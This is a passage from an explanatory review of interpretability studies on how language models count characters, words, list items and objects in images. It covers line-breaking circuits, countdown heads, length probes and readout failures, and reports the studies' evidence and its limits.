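Two circles solve this problem. Let a count of *i* sit at the angle ω*i* on one circle and a width of *k* at the angle ω*k* on the other. If the head's weights rotate the first circle by a further ωε, the dot product is proportional to

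cos(ω(*k* − *i* − ε)).

The head responds most strongly when exactly ε characters remain on the line. With ε = 8, its response peaks equally at a count of 42 on a line of 50 and a count of 72 on a line of 80. The same weights can therefore detect the approaching end of a line of any width, as long as the circle is large enough that distant counts do not share an angle.

The model's curves occupy more dimensions than a circle, but the same kind of rotation occurs. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the weights of a boundary head transformed them, the similarity rose to nearly 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

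A single boundary head may give almost the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses groups of about three heads that each rotate the curve by a different amount. In one group, the first head's output changed most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remained, the second's when 10–20 remained, and the third's when 5–15 remained. Each head's output lies nearly on a line, but the sum of the outputs is a two-dimensional curve that separates all of these distances.

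The study doesn't establish how the model derives a single line width from several earlier lines. The model might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

### Deciding whether the word fits

About 90% of the way through the network, the state contains both the room left on the line and the length of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. If both had moved the state along the same direction, the model could have recovered only their sum, and 8 characters of room with a 9-character word would have looked the same as 9 characters of room with an 8-character word. Because the directions are separate, a simple weighted sum of the state's components can approximate the difference:

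*d* = length of the next word − characters remaining.

With a limit of 50, 8 characters remain after "called". "Aluminum" and its space need 9, so *d* = 1 and the line should break. "Tin" and its space need 4, so *d* = −4 and the word fits. A flat boundary separates the cases that require a break from those that do not, so researchers call the decision linearly separable.

The researchers derived such a boundary from average states and applied it to real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that in 91% of random pairs, a position where a break belongs scored higher than one where it does not. Some remaining errors arise because the boundary uses only three dimensions, and others because the model may expect the wrong next word.

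The attribution graph gives a similar picture of this last step. Its most influential feature becomes active when the next word would overrun the line. On the "aluminum" prompt, this feature raised the score of a line break and lowered that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs were a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the break when a word only just fits. The study did not work out how the model handles words of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths.

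### Changing the count

The evidence so far shows where the model represents the count and how its heads could use it. To test whether the model does use it, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count directions from the residual stream at one early layer. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions. Removing the count directions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. General damage to the model should have worsened its other predictions as well.

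They then changed the model's character count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average state for 42 characters and adding the average for some other count *c*. They did this at three adjacent early layers for the word "called" and made a matching change for "also", the word before it. Varying *c* changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the count manifold. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional representation of characters remaining also changed the prediction. They tested these more precise substitutions on only one prompt, whereas the ablation covered many lines of text.

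A third test used the string "@@". In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, this string marks a point where a new line count might sensibly start. Some counting heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. If the model relies on these heads for its count, "@@" should also disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a break as it had before.

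They repeated the test with 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction severely, mostly strings that occur in code or as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more. The string "@@" also distorted the model's answer when the prompt asked which of two pieces of text was shorter.

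Together, these tests are strong evidence that the model uses the character count to place line breaks. However, none of them runs the identified heads and features with the rest of the network switched off, as Wang and colleagues did for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. The study therefore does not measure how much of the model's line-breaking these parts explain.

### Similar curves in open models

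Most researchers cannot inspect the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count manifold in models that anyone can download, repeating parts of the Haiku study with 1,000 web documents, all wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R² of a linear probe | Layer of best probe | Variation in first three directions |
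|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The models that placed line breaks well had smooth curves with the counts in order. In the two such models whose learned features T-Tech examined, many features responded to a limited range of counts. GPT-2 had a weaker and noisier version of both. Size does not explain the difference, because Pythia-410m placed far more breaks correctly than the largest GPT-2, a bigger model. T-Tech suggests that training data and exposure to formatted text matter more. The count was easiest to decode in somewhat later layers than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and never in the first two. Three directions usually captured most of the variation, compared with six in Claude.

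These results are correlational. Every line also had the same limit, so the number of characters since the last break determines the number remaining, and the results cannot distinguish between the two. The open models may follow the same procedure as Claude, but T-Tech did not look for the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width.

### Counting down to the end of a sentence

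A model asked to write a sentence of exactly ten words faces a similar problem, except that the prompt states the target and the length is measured in words. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied this in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using prompts that asked, for example, for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Two of them had also worked on the line-breaking study. For targets of up to ten words, almost every sentence was exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly beyond that, and the median error was still below four words for 24-word targets.

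To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts that asked for the same final word but different sentence lengths. Suppose one prompt asks for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope", the other asks for a 7-word sentence, and the model's two sentences share their first six words. The researchers stopped the 10-word sentence after the sixth word, replaced a state in its prompt with the corresponding state from the 7-word prompt, and measured the score of "telescope" as the next word. A high score meant that the model was now ending the sentence after seven words.

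Researchers patched either the number or the token after it, "-word". Patching "-word" had a large effect from about layer 4 onwards, which indicates that the model copies the target length from the number to that token. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18, so the model must have read the length from "-word" by then.

Dunefsky and colleagues next looked at which attention heads in layer 18 carried information from "-word" to the words of the sentence. Only three, which they call countdown heads, had outputs noticeably above zero. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third right at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly through the sentence and peaked just before the target, for both short and long targets. The heads split the distance to the end among themselves, much as the boundary heads do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

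The evidence for the individual heads is weaker than the evidence for layer 18. Patching showed that the model uses the length stored at "-word" and when it stops using it. The researchers selected the three heads by the size of their outputs and did not switch them off to see whether the model lost its place.

### Targets that the model has to infer

In line-breaking, the model must infer the limit from earlier lines. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether Llama can also count down to an inferred target by giving it prompts containing two random strings of letters and digits, both the same length and enclosed in backticks. The model then tended to predict that a third string would end at about that length.

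The researchers suspected that the model stores the length of each string at the closing backtick. In one prompt the first two strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters, and in another they had between 10 and 24. The researchers copied the states of the two closing backticks from the second prompt into the first. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it had read the short strings themselves. Because the copying replaced everything the model stored at the backticks, the experiment does not show which heads read the length.

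A comparison of keys links the inferred lengths to the countdown heads. The researchers collected the keys, which all three heads share, at the closing backticks of random strings, the end markers of DNA sequences, and "-word" in requests for sentences. They then matched each length in one type of prompt to the length in another type with the most similar key. The matches fell close to a straight line (r² between 0.93 and 0.97), so a given number of words corresponds to a roughly proportional number of characters. The model thus appears to store stated and inferred targets in a similar format, although this part of the evidence is observational.

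The heads also have the same geometry as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The target lengths in their keys lie on one curve, and the current positions in their queries lie on another. In two of the three heads, each position is most similar to the target length equal to it, so attention peaks as the string reaches its expected end. The third head is somewhat skewed, with earlier positions matching longer targets.

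The rippled curves found in both models are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the way the models use them. The simulation in the line-breaking study produced ripples simply by packing many points into a few dimensions, so two networks could acquire them independently and use them differently. The stronger evidence is that, in both models, several heads with different ranges line up the current position on one curve with a target on another. The two studies support a recurring method of comparing position and target, but they do not show that the models share the same circuit in every detail. Researchers have tested the full sequence, including the word-length decision, only in Claude.

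### How widely does Llama use the countdown?

Dunefsky and colleagues also searched for other uses of the countdown. They built probes from the output of layer 18, each meant to respond at a certain distance from the end of a sentence. The probe for two words before the end, for instance, was the average output at that point minus the average output at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and on 5,000 conversations between users and chatbots.

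The probes responded strongly in passages such as tweets (at most 280 characters) quoted in news articles and SHA-256 hashes (always 64 characters). They also responded near the ends of cells in text tables, and in sequences of coin tosses, rounded numbers and haikus. In many of these cases the model would have to infer the target from the type of text.

This survey suggests where to look for the countdown, but does not show that the model uses the countdown in those tasks. A language model labelled the passages with strong responses, and the researchers picked examples they found interesting. They did not report how many of the other passages had nothing to do with a countdown, and they did not intervene on the tweets, hashes or tables. A probe might instead respond to something that often accompanies the end of a sequence, such as the expectation of a closing symbol. The DNA example led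 to the experiments on repeated strings. Transplanting lengths between tables or hashes in a similar way would test whether the mechanism extends to them.

### Estimating how much of an answer is left

A model's internal states may indicate how long its answer will be, even though most answers have no target length. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found information about output length in the second attention layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the number of tokens remaining in an answer.

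They compared the probes with two simpler predictions. One is always the median number of remaining tokens for the task. The other is a countdown that starts from an estimate of the total length, based on the model's state at the end of the prompt, and subtracts one for every token. If the probe beats the countdown, the states during the answer must contain new information about its length. The table gives average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

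| Task | Constant median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions with reasoning | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |

The probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and task, but beat the countdown by more than one token in only 13. For the multiple-choice questions in the table, reading the state during the answer did not improve the prediction. On the mathematics problems, a probe trained on shuffled labels did barely better than the constant median. Some error is unavoidable because the models generated text partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to the same mathematics problem, an answer's length typically differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens.

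The probes trained on ordinary questions did better than always predicting the median on other tasks in 29 of 44 cases. Those trained on artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28, both times on another counting task. When the model has to count to 200, the number in the prompt fixes the length, so a probe can learn to read that number instead of a general estimate of length.

In one experiment, the estimate seemed to change when a model reconsidered its answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times while solving mathematics problems, and the predicted remaining length rose by an average of about 73 tokens at those points, compared with a change of −0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The increase might reflect extra work that the model was about to do, or the probe may have learned to respond to the word "Wait" because a long continuation usually follows it. The researchers did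 not control for the second possibility.

They also tried to change the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the mathematics problems by adding the probe's direction to the model's states at layer 24 or subtracting it. Average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without intervention. They chose this layer and range of steering strengths after trying three layers. At layer 16, a modest push in the direction that should lengthen answers made 67% of them reach the cutoff of 1,024 tokens, while the same push at layer 8 made answers shorter. Merzouk and colleagues did not test random directions, and they point out that steering does not show that the model normally uses this estimate. The length information can clearly be decoded, but the evidence that the model uses it is much weaker than it is for the line-breaking count.

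In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to estimate the length of summaries they had written to targets of 100 to 400 tokens. All three were less accurate on longer summaries. The researchers then used an external program to insert the current count at the end of each sentence as the model wrote. Llama-3.1-8B was able to use this count without further training, and its average deviation from the requested length fell from 109 tokens to 34.

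## How does a model count the items in a list or a long document?

Every token adds to the length of a line of text, but counting the items in a list or document means counting only some tokens, such as the fruit names in a list of fruits but not the commas. Attention is well suited to picking out those tokens, but it averages over them, which obscures how many there were.

### Reading a count off one attention weight

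The hand-built circuit for the fruit list got round this by including the opening bracket in the average. The start token, a marker that many models receive before every text, can play the same role. If a head attends equally to the start token and to *n* matching items, and ignores everything else, then

weight on the start token = 1/(*n* + 1).

| Matching items | Weight on the start token | Drop with one more item |
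|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0076 |
| 11 | 0.0833 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

An MLP block then has to recover the count from the weight by computing *n* = 1/weight − 1. This becomes harder as the weight shrinks. An error of 0.001 in the weight changes the recovered count by about 0.1 when there are 10 items, but by about 10 when there are 100. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number of neurons in the MLP block must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text for a closely related construction.

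Without a start token or position information, a model can fail to distinguish even short sequences. For example, if a head at a "0" gives each "0" three times as much weight as each "1", the zero in "10" receives 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the attention. The two zeros in "1100" together receive 6/(6 + 2), which is also 75%, so the head outputs the same mixture for both sequences. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the model has no position information and each token can attend to all the others, the sequences remain indistinguishable through every layer, and only the ratio of ones to zeros is preserved. Adding a start token makes the sequences distinguishable. If it has the same weight as a "1", it receives 1/5 of the attention in "10" and 1/9 in "1100".

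Language models avoid this exact problem because they have position information and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but a milder version remains. Barbero and colleagues compared runs of ones that differed in length by a single digit. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the final states was close to the rounding error of the model's arithmetic by a length of about 50. When the task was to copy a long run of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct.

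### Does training produce this construction?

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer models to report how often each letter in a sequence occurs. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The sequences in their main experiment had 10 letters from an alphabet of 32, and the models had no position information.

One model with a start token reached 99.9% accuracy with only two hidden neurons in its MLP block. Each letter's attention weight on the start token depended on how often that letter occurred. When the researchers fed the MLP block artificial mixtures, the predicted count changed with the start token's share. But the model did not follow the 1/(*n* + 1) rule exactly. Its letters attended more to different letters than to identical ones, so with the length fixed at ten, the start token's share should rise with the count instead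 of falling.

Models with the same type of attention but no start token approached perfect accuracy only when the MLP block had roughly one or more hidden neurons for each of the 32 letters. Behrens and colleagues explain that such a block works as an inventory, with a separate detector for each letter.

In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) gave small models a harder task. Each input had 512 symbols, mostly zeros and ones, with brackets around four regions, and the models had to count the ones in each region. In the best model, the final attention step attended only to the start token and the ones in the relevant region. Attention to one of these two sources pushed the prediction toward larger numbers, attention to the other pushed it toward smaller ones, and the balance determined the answer. The predictions spread over more neighboring numbers as the count grew.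 Other models did equally well on the training format but failed on shorter sequences or on inputs with three regions. Golkar and colleagues traced these failures to models using tokens other than the start token as the fixed reference.

The evidence from pretrained language models is thinner. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found a feature in the output of a first-layer head of GPT-2 Small that tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. They relate the feature to earlier theoretical work on counting with a start token, but their few example texts do not establish that the head uses the start token to count, or that GPT-2 uses the result. The line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a large model counts with attention weights, using the previous line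 break as the fixed token.

### A running count at each item

A head that gets the total from one attention weight doesn't need a running count. Hasani and colleagues found evidence that models do keep one as they process a list. They studied lists of one to nine fruits, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, with the question sometimes before the list and sometimes after it.

When the question came after the list, zeroing the model's states for the whole list lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.73 on average, while zeroing those for the question lowered it by only 0.03. Zeroing the states for just the last item lowered it by 0.95. The information that determines the answer is therefore in the list, much of it at the end.

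The researchers then used CountScope to read the state at each item. When the question came before the list and the list repeated one fruit, the state at each item produced that item's position. The probability was at least 0.94 for each of the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. Larger counts appeared in later layers, with the readings for one to nine emerging between about layer 5 and layer 16 of the model's 28.

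These readings suggest a counter that goes up by one at each item. To test this, Hasani and colleagues took the states of the last *k* items in one list and put them in place of the first *k* items in another. Suppose the source list has six apples, the target list has four, and *k* is 2. If the model counts the target list afresh, it should answer 4. If it continues from the transplanted count, the third apple becomes number seven and the fourth becomes number eight. In general,

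expected answer = source count + target count − *k*.

With the question first and *k* = 2, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer an average probability of 0.82. The model apparently continued from the count in the transplanted states, without recounting the earlier items.

Transplanting a single item gave the expected answer a probability of almost zero. The causal influence score was 0.23, but this came entirely from a fall in the probability of the old answer, so the transplant disrupted the count without moving it to the predicted value. The effect was also weak when the question followed the list, where transplanting two items gave the expected answer a probability of only 0.10. The evidence for a counter that continues from its last value therefore comes mainly from prompts that put the question before the list. The zeroing experiment shows that a list also carries the number when the question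 comes last, but not how the model arrived at it.

### Which count does the model report?

Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model uses the highest running count in a list, rather than simply reading the count at the last item. They tested this by swapping the final items of lists of different lengths. When the last item of a three-item list replaced the last item of a seven-item list, the answer tended to be 6, the highest running count still in the list, whereas reading only the last item would give 3. When the transplanted item came from a longer list, the answer tended to match the length of that list. These results show a tendency rather than a strict rule. When the question came first, the causal influence scores were 0.25 and 0.54 for one transplanted item, depending on which list was longer, and 0.49 and 0.80 for two.

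A model keeps more than one counter when a list groups several types of fruit. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, CountScope read 2, 3 and 4 at the ends of the groups. When apples resumed after three oranges, their count restarted from one, but it continued if only a single different fruit had interrupted them. If the count restarts, answering a question about all the apples would require the model to add the counts of separate groups or find the total some other way.

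The researchers could also change the count directly by adding the difference between the average states at two list positions. In Qwen2.5, this shifted the answer towards the intended number, with causal influence scores between 0.60 and 0.85 for shifts of one to four. Differences calculated from lists of fruits also worked on lists of animals, so this part of the state is not specific to fruit.

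### Fruits or commas?

In lists of different fruits, the running count was much harder to read from the fruits themselves. CountScope gave the correct position a probability of 0.69 at the fourth fruit, 0.26 at the sixth and 0.07 at the seventh. From the second comma onwards, however, each comma produced the number of the next item with a probability of at least 0.90, so the third comma produced 4. The commas in a mixed list therefore carry a more reliable count than the fruits, which fits the large drop in performance when the researchers overwrote every comma with the first.

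Another experiment tested how well two models count when the separators between items change. The table gives their accuracy on lists of one repeated fruit when the question comes before the list.

| Separators | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal commas | 92% | 94% |
| Other symbols in place of some commas | 8% | 11% |
| Some commas missing | 14% | 11% |
| Some commas repeated | 17% | 44% |
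| No commas | 100% | 25% |

Qwen2.5 can evidently count repeated words without commas, but irregular commas make it miscount. Llama 3 depends on commas more. In the transplant experiments with two items, the comma alone also moved Llama's answer to the expected number more often than the fruits alone did, while in Qwen the fruits had the larger effect. Even two models of similar size do not seem to rely on words and separators in the same way.

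All these results come from artificial lists of at most nine items, built from nine fruit names. Separators reliably indicate the number of items in such a list, but an ordinary document, where the items may be pages apart, has no comparable marker.

### Records scattered through a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They took passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens from Paul Graham's essays and inserted 1 to 20 sentences, each giving a city's score in an audit. The model had to say how many of these sentences the passage contained. The researchers compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning in 12 models or pairs of models, including some from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families.

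When models answered directly, their median accuracy across the 12 comparisons fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20, in passages of only 1,000 tokens. Written reasoning raised average accuracy over all counts and lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

To find out why, Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered directly, some heads at the point of the answer attended to many of the records at once. The researchers call this broad retrieval and score each head by

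*B* = *M* × exp(*H*)/*N*.

Here *M* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the records, *N* is the number of records, and exp(*H*) is the effective number of records the head attends to, where *H* is the entropy of how that attention is divided among them. A head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over ten records scores 0.6 × 10/10 = 0.6. If it puts all 60% on one of the ten, it scores 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06. For the highest-scoring heads, exp(*H*) was about 80% of *N*.

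The states that these heads collect encode the count only approximately. A linear probe predicted how many records had appeared so far with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. In a stricter test, the researchers averaged the states for each running count from 1 to 10, then assigned new states to the nearest average. Only 46% of the assignments were right in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, where guessing would give 10%. Both results can hold because a state that falls between the averages for six and seven adds little error to the linear probe's prediction but is often assigned to the wrong count.

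The researchers also tried to change the answer by pushing the state at the last record along the direction the probe had found. This did not reliably raise or lower the answer as intended at any layer. The test used only ten prompts of three records for each model. Its method also differed from that of Hasani and colleagues, who made successful shifts in short lists using the difference between average states at particular positions instead of a direction chosen for prediction. The average states in the long passages vary mainly in three directions, so pushing along one line may produce a state that rarely occurs in the model. And if the answer draws on all the records, changing the last one may have little effect. The failed test therefore does not rule out that the model uses the counts at the records.

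Other interventions show that counting depends on the records and the heads. Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text, then restored the original states at those positions. Restoring them in the first layer removed about half of the counting error, but restoring them in later layers had little effect, as would be expected if the heads had already collected the information. Switching off the broad-retrieval heads changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count.

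### What changes when the model writes the records down

When the model reasons in writing, it usually lists the records one at a time. Just before it writes each one, some attention heads attend mainly to that record in the passage. In one example from Qwen3-8B, a head gave the next record about 90% of the attention it gave to records. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval. It breaks counting into a series of simpler searches for the next record.

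The model's internal states are also more distinct at the written items. On 30 passages with ten records each, the nearest-average test identified the running count from 98% of the states at written items, compared with 46% of the states at the original records when the model answered directly. This comparison favors written reasoning in several ways. The researchers selected passages for which the reasoning was correct, complete and numbered in order, so the written numerals could themselves make the states easy to tell apart. They also read the states at different layers, and took one set from the passage and the other from the model's own text. The result shows that a successful numbered list provides clear internal counts, but it doesn't show that reasoning always makes an unclear count clearer.

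The researchers then switched off the heads that each way of answering relies on and compared the damage with that from switching off random heads in the same layers.

| Effect of switching heads off | Qwen: selected | Qwen: random | Gemma: selected | Gemma: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: change in the answer, as a share of the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Written reasoning: rise in failures to write the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
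| Written reasoning: rise in wrong final counts | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The failures to write the next record are the strongest evidence about written reasoning, because removing random heads had little effect on them. Final counts are less specific evidence because the researchers kept the heads off for the rest of the answer, and even removing random heads often made the total wrong.

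If the model's place in the list is part of its internal state, changing that state should make it skip a record. Shan and colleagues tested this on lists without numerals. For example, they replaced the state at the fifth written item with the state from the sixth. The model would normally write the sixth record next, but after this change it should write the seventh. Over several positions, the model skipped ahead as predicted in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When the researchers instead replaced the states with the model's own, it skipped ahead in 0 trials with Qwen and 2 with Gemma. After a successful skip, the model almost always wrote the correct next record too.

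This is good evidence that the state guides the next search, but the state need not contain a number. The researchers acknowledge that it also holds the content of the sixth record. A model could continue correctly by finding the record after that city in the passage, without counting the records.

The model gets the total from the list it wrote while reasoning. When the researchers erased the original records at the point of the final answer but kept the reasoning, accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. When they erased the reasoning but kept the records, accuracy fell to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. To give the final answer, the model can count its own short list instead of the items in a long document, or copy the last number if the list is numbered.

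Errors can still build up. If each search has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of finding every record is 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% for 5 records and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% for 20. Longer passages may make each search less reliable, which would help explain why written reasoning also does worse when many records are spread over a long text.

Shan and colleagues found the same two methods in small models they trained from scratch to count certain letters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. A four-layer model trained to write out each matching letter reached 95% accuracy and developed heads that attend to the next match. An otherwise identical model trained to answer directly reached 21% and developed heads that attend to many matches at once. The researchers trained only one model of each type, but the contrast suggests that the format of the training examples can determine which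 method a model learns.

### Splitting the input

Another way to keep each count small is to divide the input before the model reads it. *Mechanistic interpretability of large-scale counting in LLMs through a system-2 strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a study of text that Shan and colleagues cite, examines how models combine partial counts from explicitly divided inputs.

The earlier study by Hasani and colleagues tried something similar with images, asking Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that accepts both images and text, to count between 10 and 20 simple shapes. Drawing lines that divided each image into four regions raised accuracy from 10.0% to 50.4%, although the model still had to give the total as a single number. When the model reasoned in writing about the undivided images, its accuracy was only 15.3%. With CountScope, the average probability of the correct local count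 in the last three regions was 0.37, against 0.18 for the same areas without lines. This fits the separate counters found for groups of fruit, with the lines acting as interruptions that start a new count. It is still unclear how the model adds the regional counts together.

### Counting objects in images

Unlike the items in a list, the objects in an image have no obvious order. The vision encoder, which prepares the image for the language model, also lets every patch of the image exchange information with every other, so information about the number of objects can end up in patches that don't contain them. In images of one to five shapes, Hasani and colleagues found that patches of empty background often gave a clearer count than patches containing shapes. At the largest of three image sizes, CountScope gave the correct number a probability of 0.61 from the background patches and 0.42 from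 the shape patches. When there was little empty space, the shape patches were more informative.

*Counting Circuits* traced the count from the image to the answer in the same model, using activation patching on 100 pairs of images of black dots. The images in each pair had the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five.

Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect before layer 15. From layer 15 onwards this effect fell sharply, while the effect of replacing the last token of the prompt rose to a peak at layer 23. The information therefore seems to pass from the image to the text between about layers 15 and 22. The logit lens result is consistent with this. The correct numeral began to appear among the ten highest-scoring tokens between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first in the last two layers.

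The study then repeated the replacement one attention head at a time to find the 43 heads that matter most for counting. To interpret them, the researchers built a tool called HeadLens, which isolates the output of one head and translates it into words from the model's vocabulary. They describe four types:

- **Visual grounding heads**, in the early layers, pick up properties such as color and shape from the image.
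- **Cross-modal routing heads**, in the middle layers, turn visual information into number concepts.
- **Counting aggregation heads**, in the late layers, attend mostly to the text and produce words that closely match the final answer.
- **Awareness heads**, two heads in the late layers, register whether objects are present and how difficult they are to count.

The evidence that the heads matter is stronger than the evidence for these roles. Replacing a head's output affects the answer, but the roles are inferred largely from where the head attends and which words HeadLens produces. HeadLens, like the logit lens, provides only correlational evidence.

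*Counting Circuits* also warns against relying on probes with such simple images, because a linear probe can predict the number of objects with over 99% accuracy before the language model starts processing the image.

The researchers used their findings to design fine-tuning, or further training, that targets particular layers and heads. They trained models only to count, using 8,000 artificial images of dots and colored polygons. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose by an average of 8.36 percentage points on other counting tests, including ones with real objects, and by 1.54 points on broader tests of visual reasoning. They take this as a sign that counting shares parts with other visual tasks, since many of the important heads also contribute to those tasks. The gain on other counting tests supports the proposed circuit only to the extent that training these heads helps more than training an equal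 number of others, because practice with counting could improve a model whichever parts it changes. The smaller gain on visual reasoning is even harder to attribute to counting, because extra practice at reading images carefully might also produce it.

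## Why do models that hold the right count give the wrong answer?

When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and the larger Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Yet Venkatesh (2026) found in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that a linear probe can closely recover the number of apples from both models' internal states. This is a readout failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer although the right one can be decoded from its internal states.

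Three other studies of text report similar mismatches. Ait Hou and colleagues found them in lists of different words, Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, in passages that mention cats and other animals, and Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, in letters within words. Researchers disagree about the cause. Venkatesh, like Datta and colleagues, attributes the mismatches to late layers that push the output away from the right number. Garcia argues that the model stores the count in a form that the output step cannot use, while Ait Hou and colleagues doubt that one cause covers all models. All these accounts rely on probes, which can recover the right number from something other than the count.

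### Does a late layer overwrite the right count?

Venkatesh tested five small chat models. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B counted the ten apples correctly, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and the two Llama models did not. In the three that failed, the logit lens showed that the wrong answer settled at an MLP block 85–93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count.

But the number that the block replaced was usually already wrong. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number in the logit lens just before the block was 12 for every list of eight to fifteen apples, which was right only for the list of twelve. The block changed it to 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number was 10 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples, which was right only for the list of ten. The block changed it to 14.

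If the block were suppressing a right answer, removing the block should make the model give that answer. Venkatesh tested this by setting the block's output to zero in both models and, in the larger one, also by replacing it with an average.

| Apples in the list | Llama-1B, intact | Llama-1B, block set to zero | Llama-3B, block set to zero | Llama-3B, block replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
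| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-1B, the ablation never corrected an answer, and it made the only right answer wrong. In Llama-3B, mean ablation gave three right answers. Only the one for eleven apples looks like a correction, since Venkatesh reports that this model's accuracy collapses at ten. Even that one is doubtful, because the average came from lists of ten different words, for which the model usually answers 11, so the average itself may have pushed the model toward 11. Both kinds of ablation in Llama-3B raised the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one at every length. The block therefore contributes to the error, but removing it does not reliably restore the right answer.

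The error also depends on format. When Venkatesh separated the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars, Llama-3B answered 10, and the same block favored the right answer. Llama-1B answered 8 for ten copies of every word or letter tested, but correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. The error looks more like a learned response to a particular kind of list than a general inability to count, although the internal analysis used only one prompt per condition.

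Datta and colleagues also found late changes. They gave 12 models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Accuracy was barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

The researchers then followed about 100 wrong answers through the layers with the logit lens. They measured

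gap = P(the model's answer) − P(right answer).

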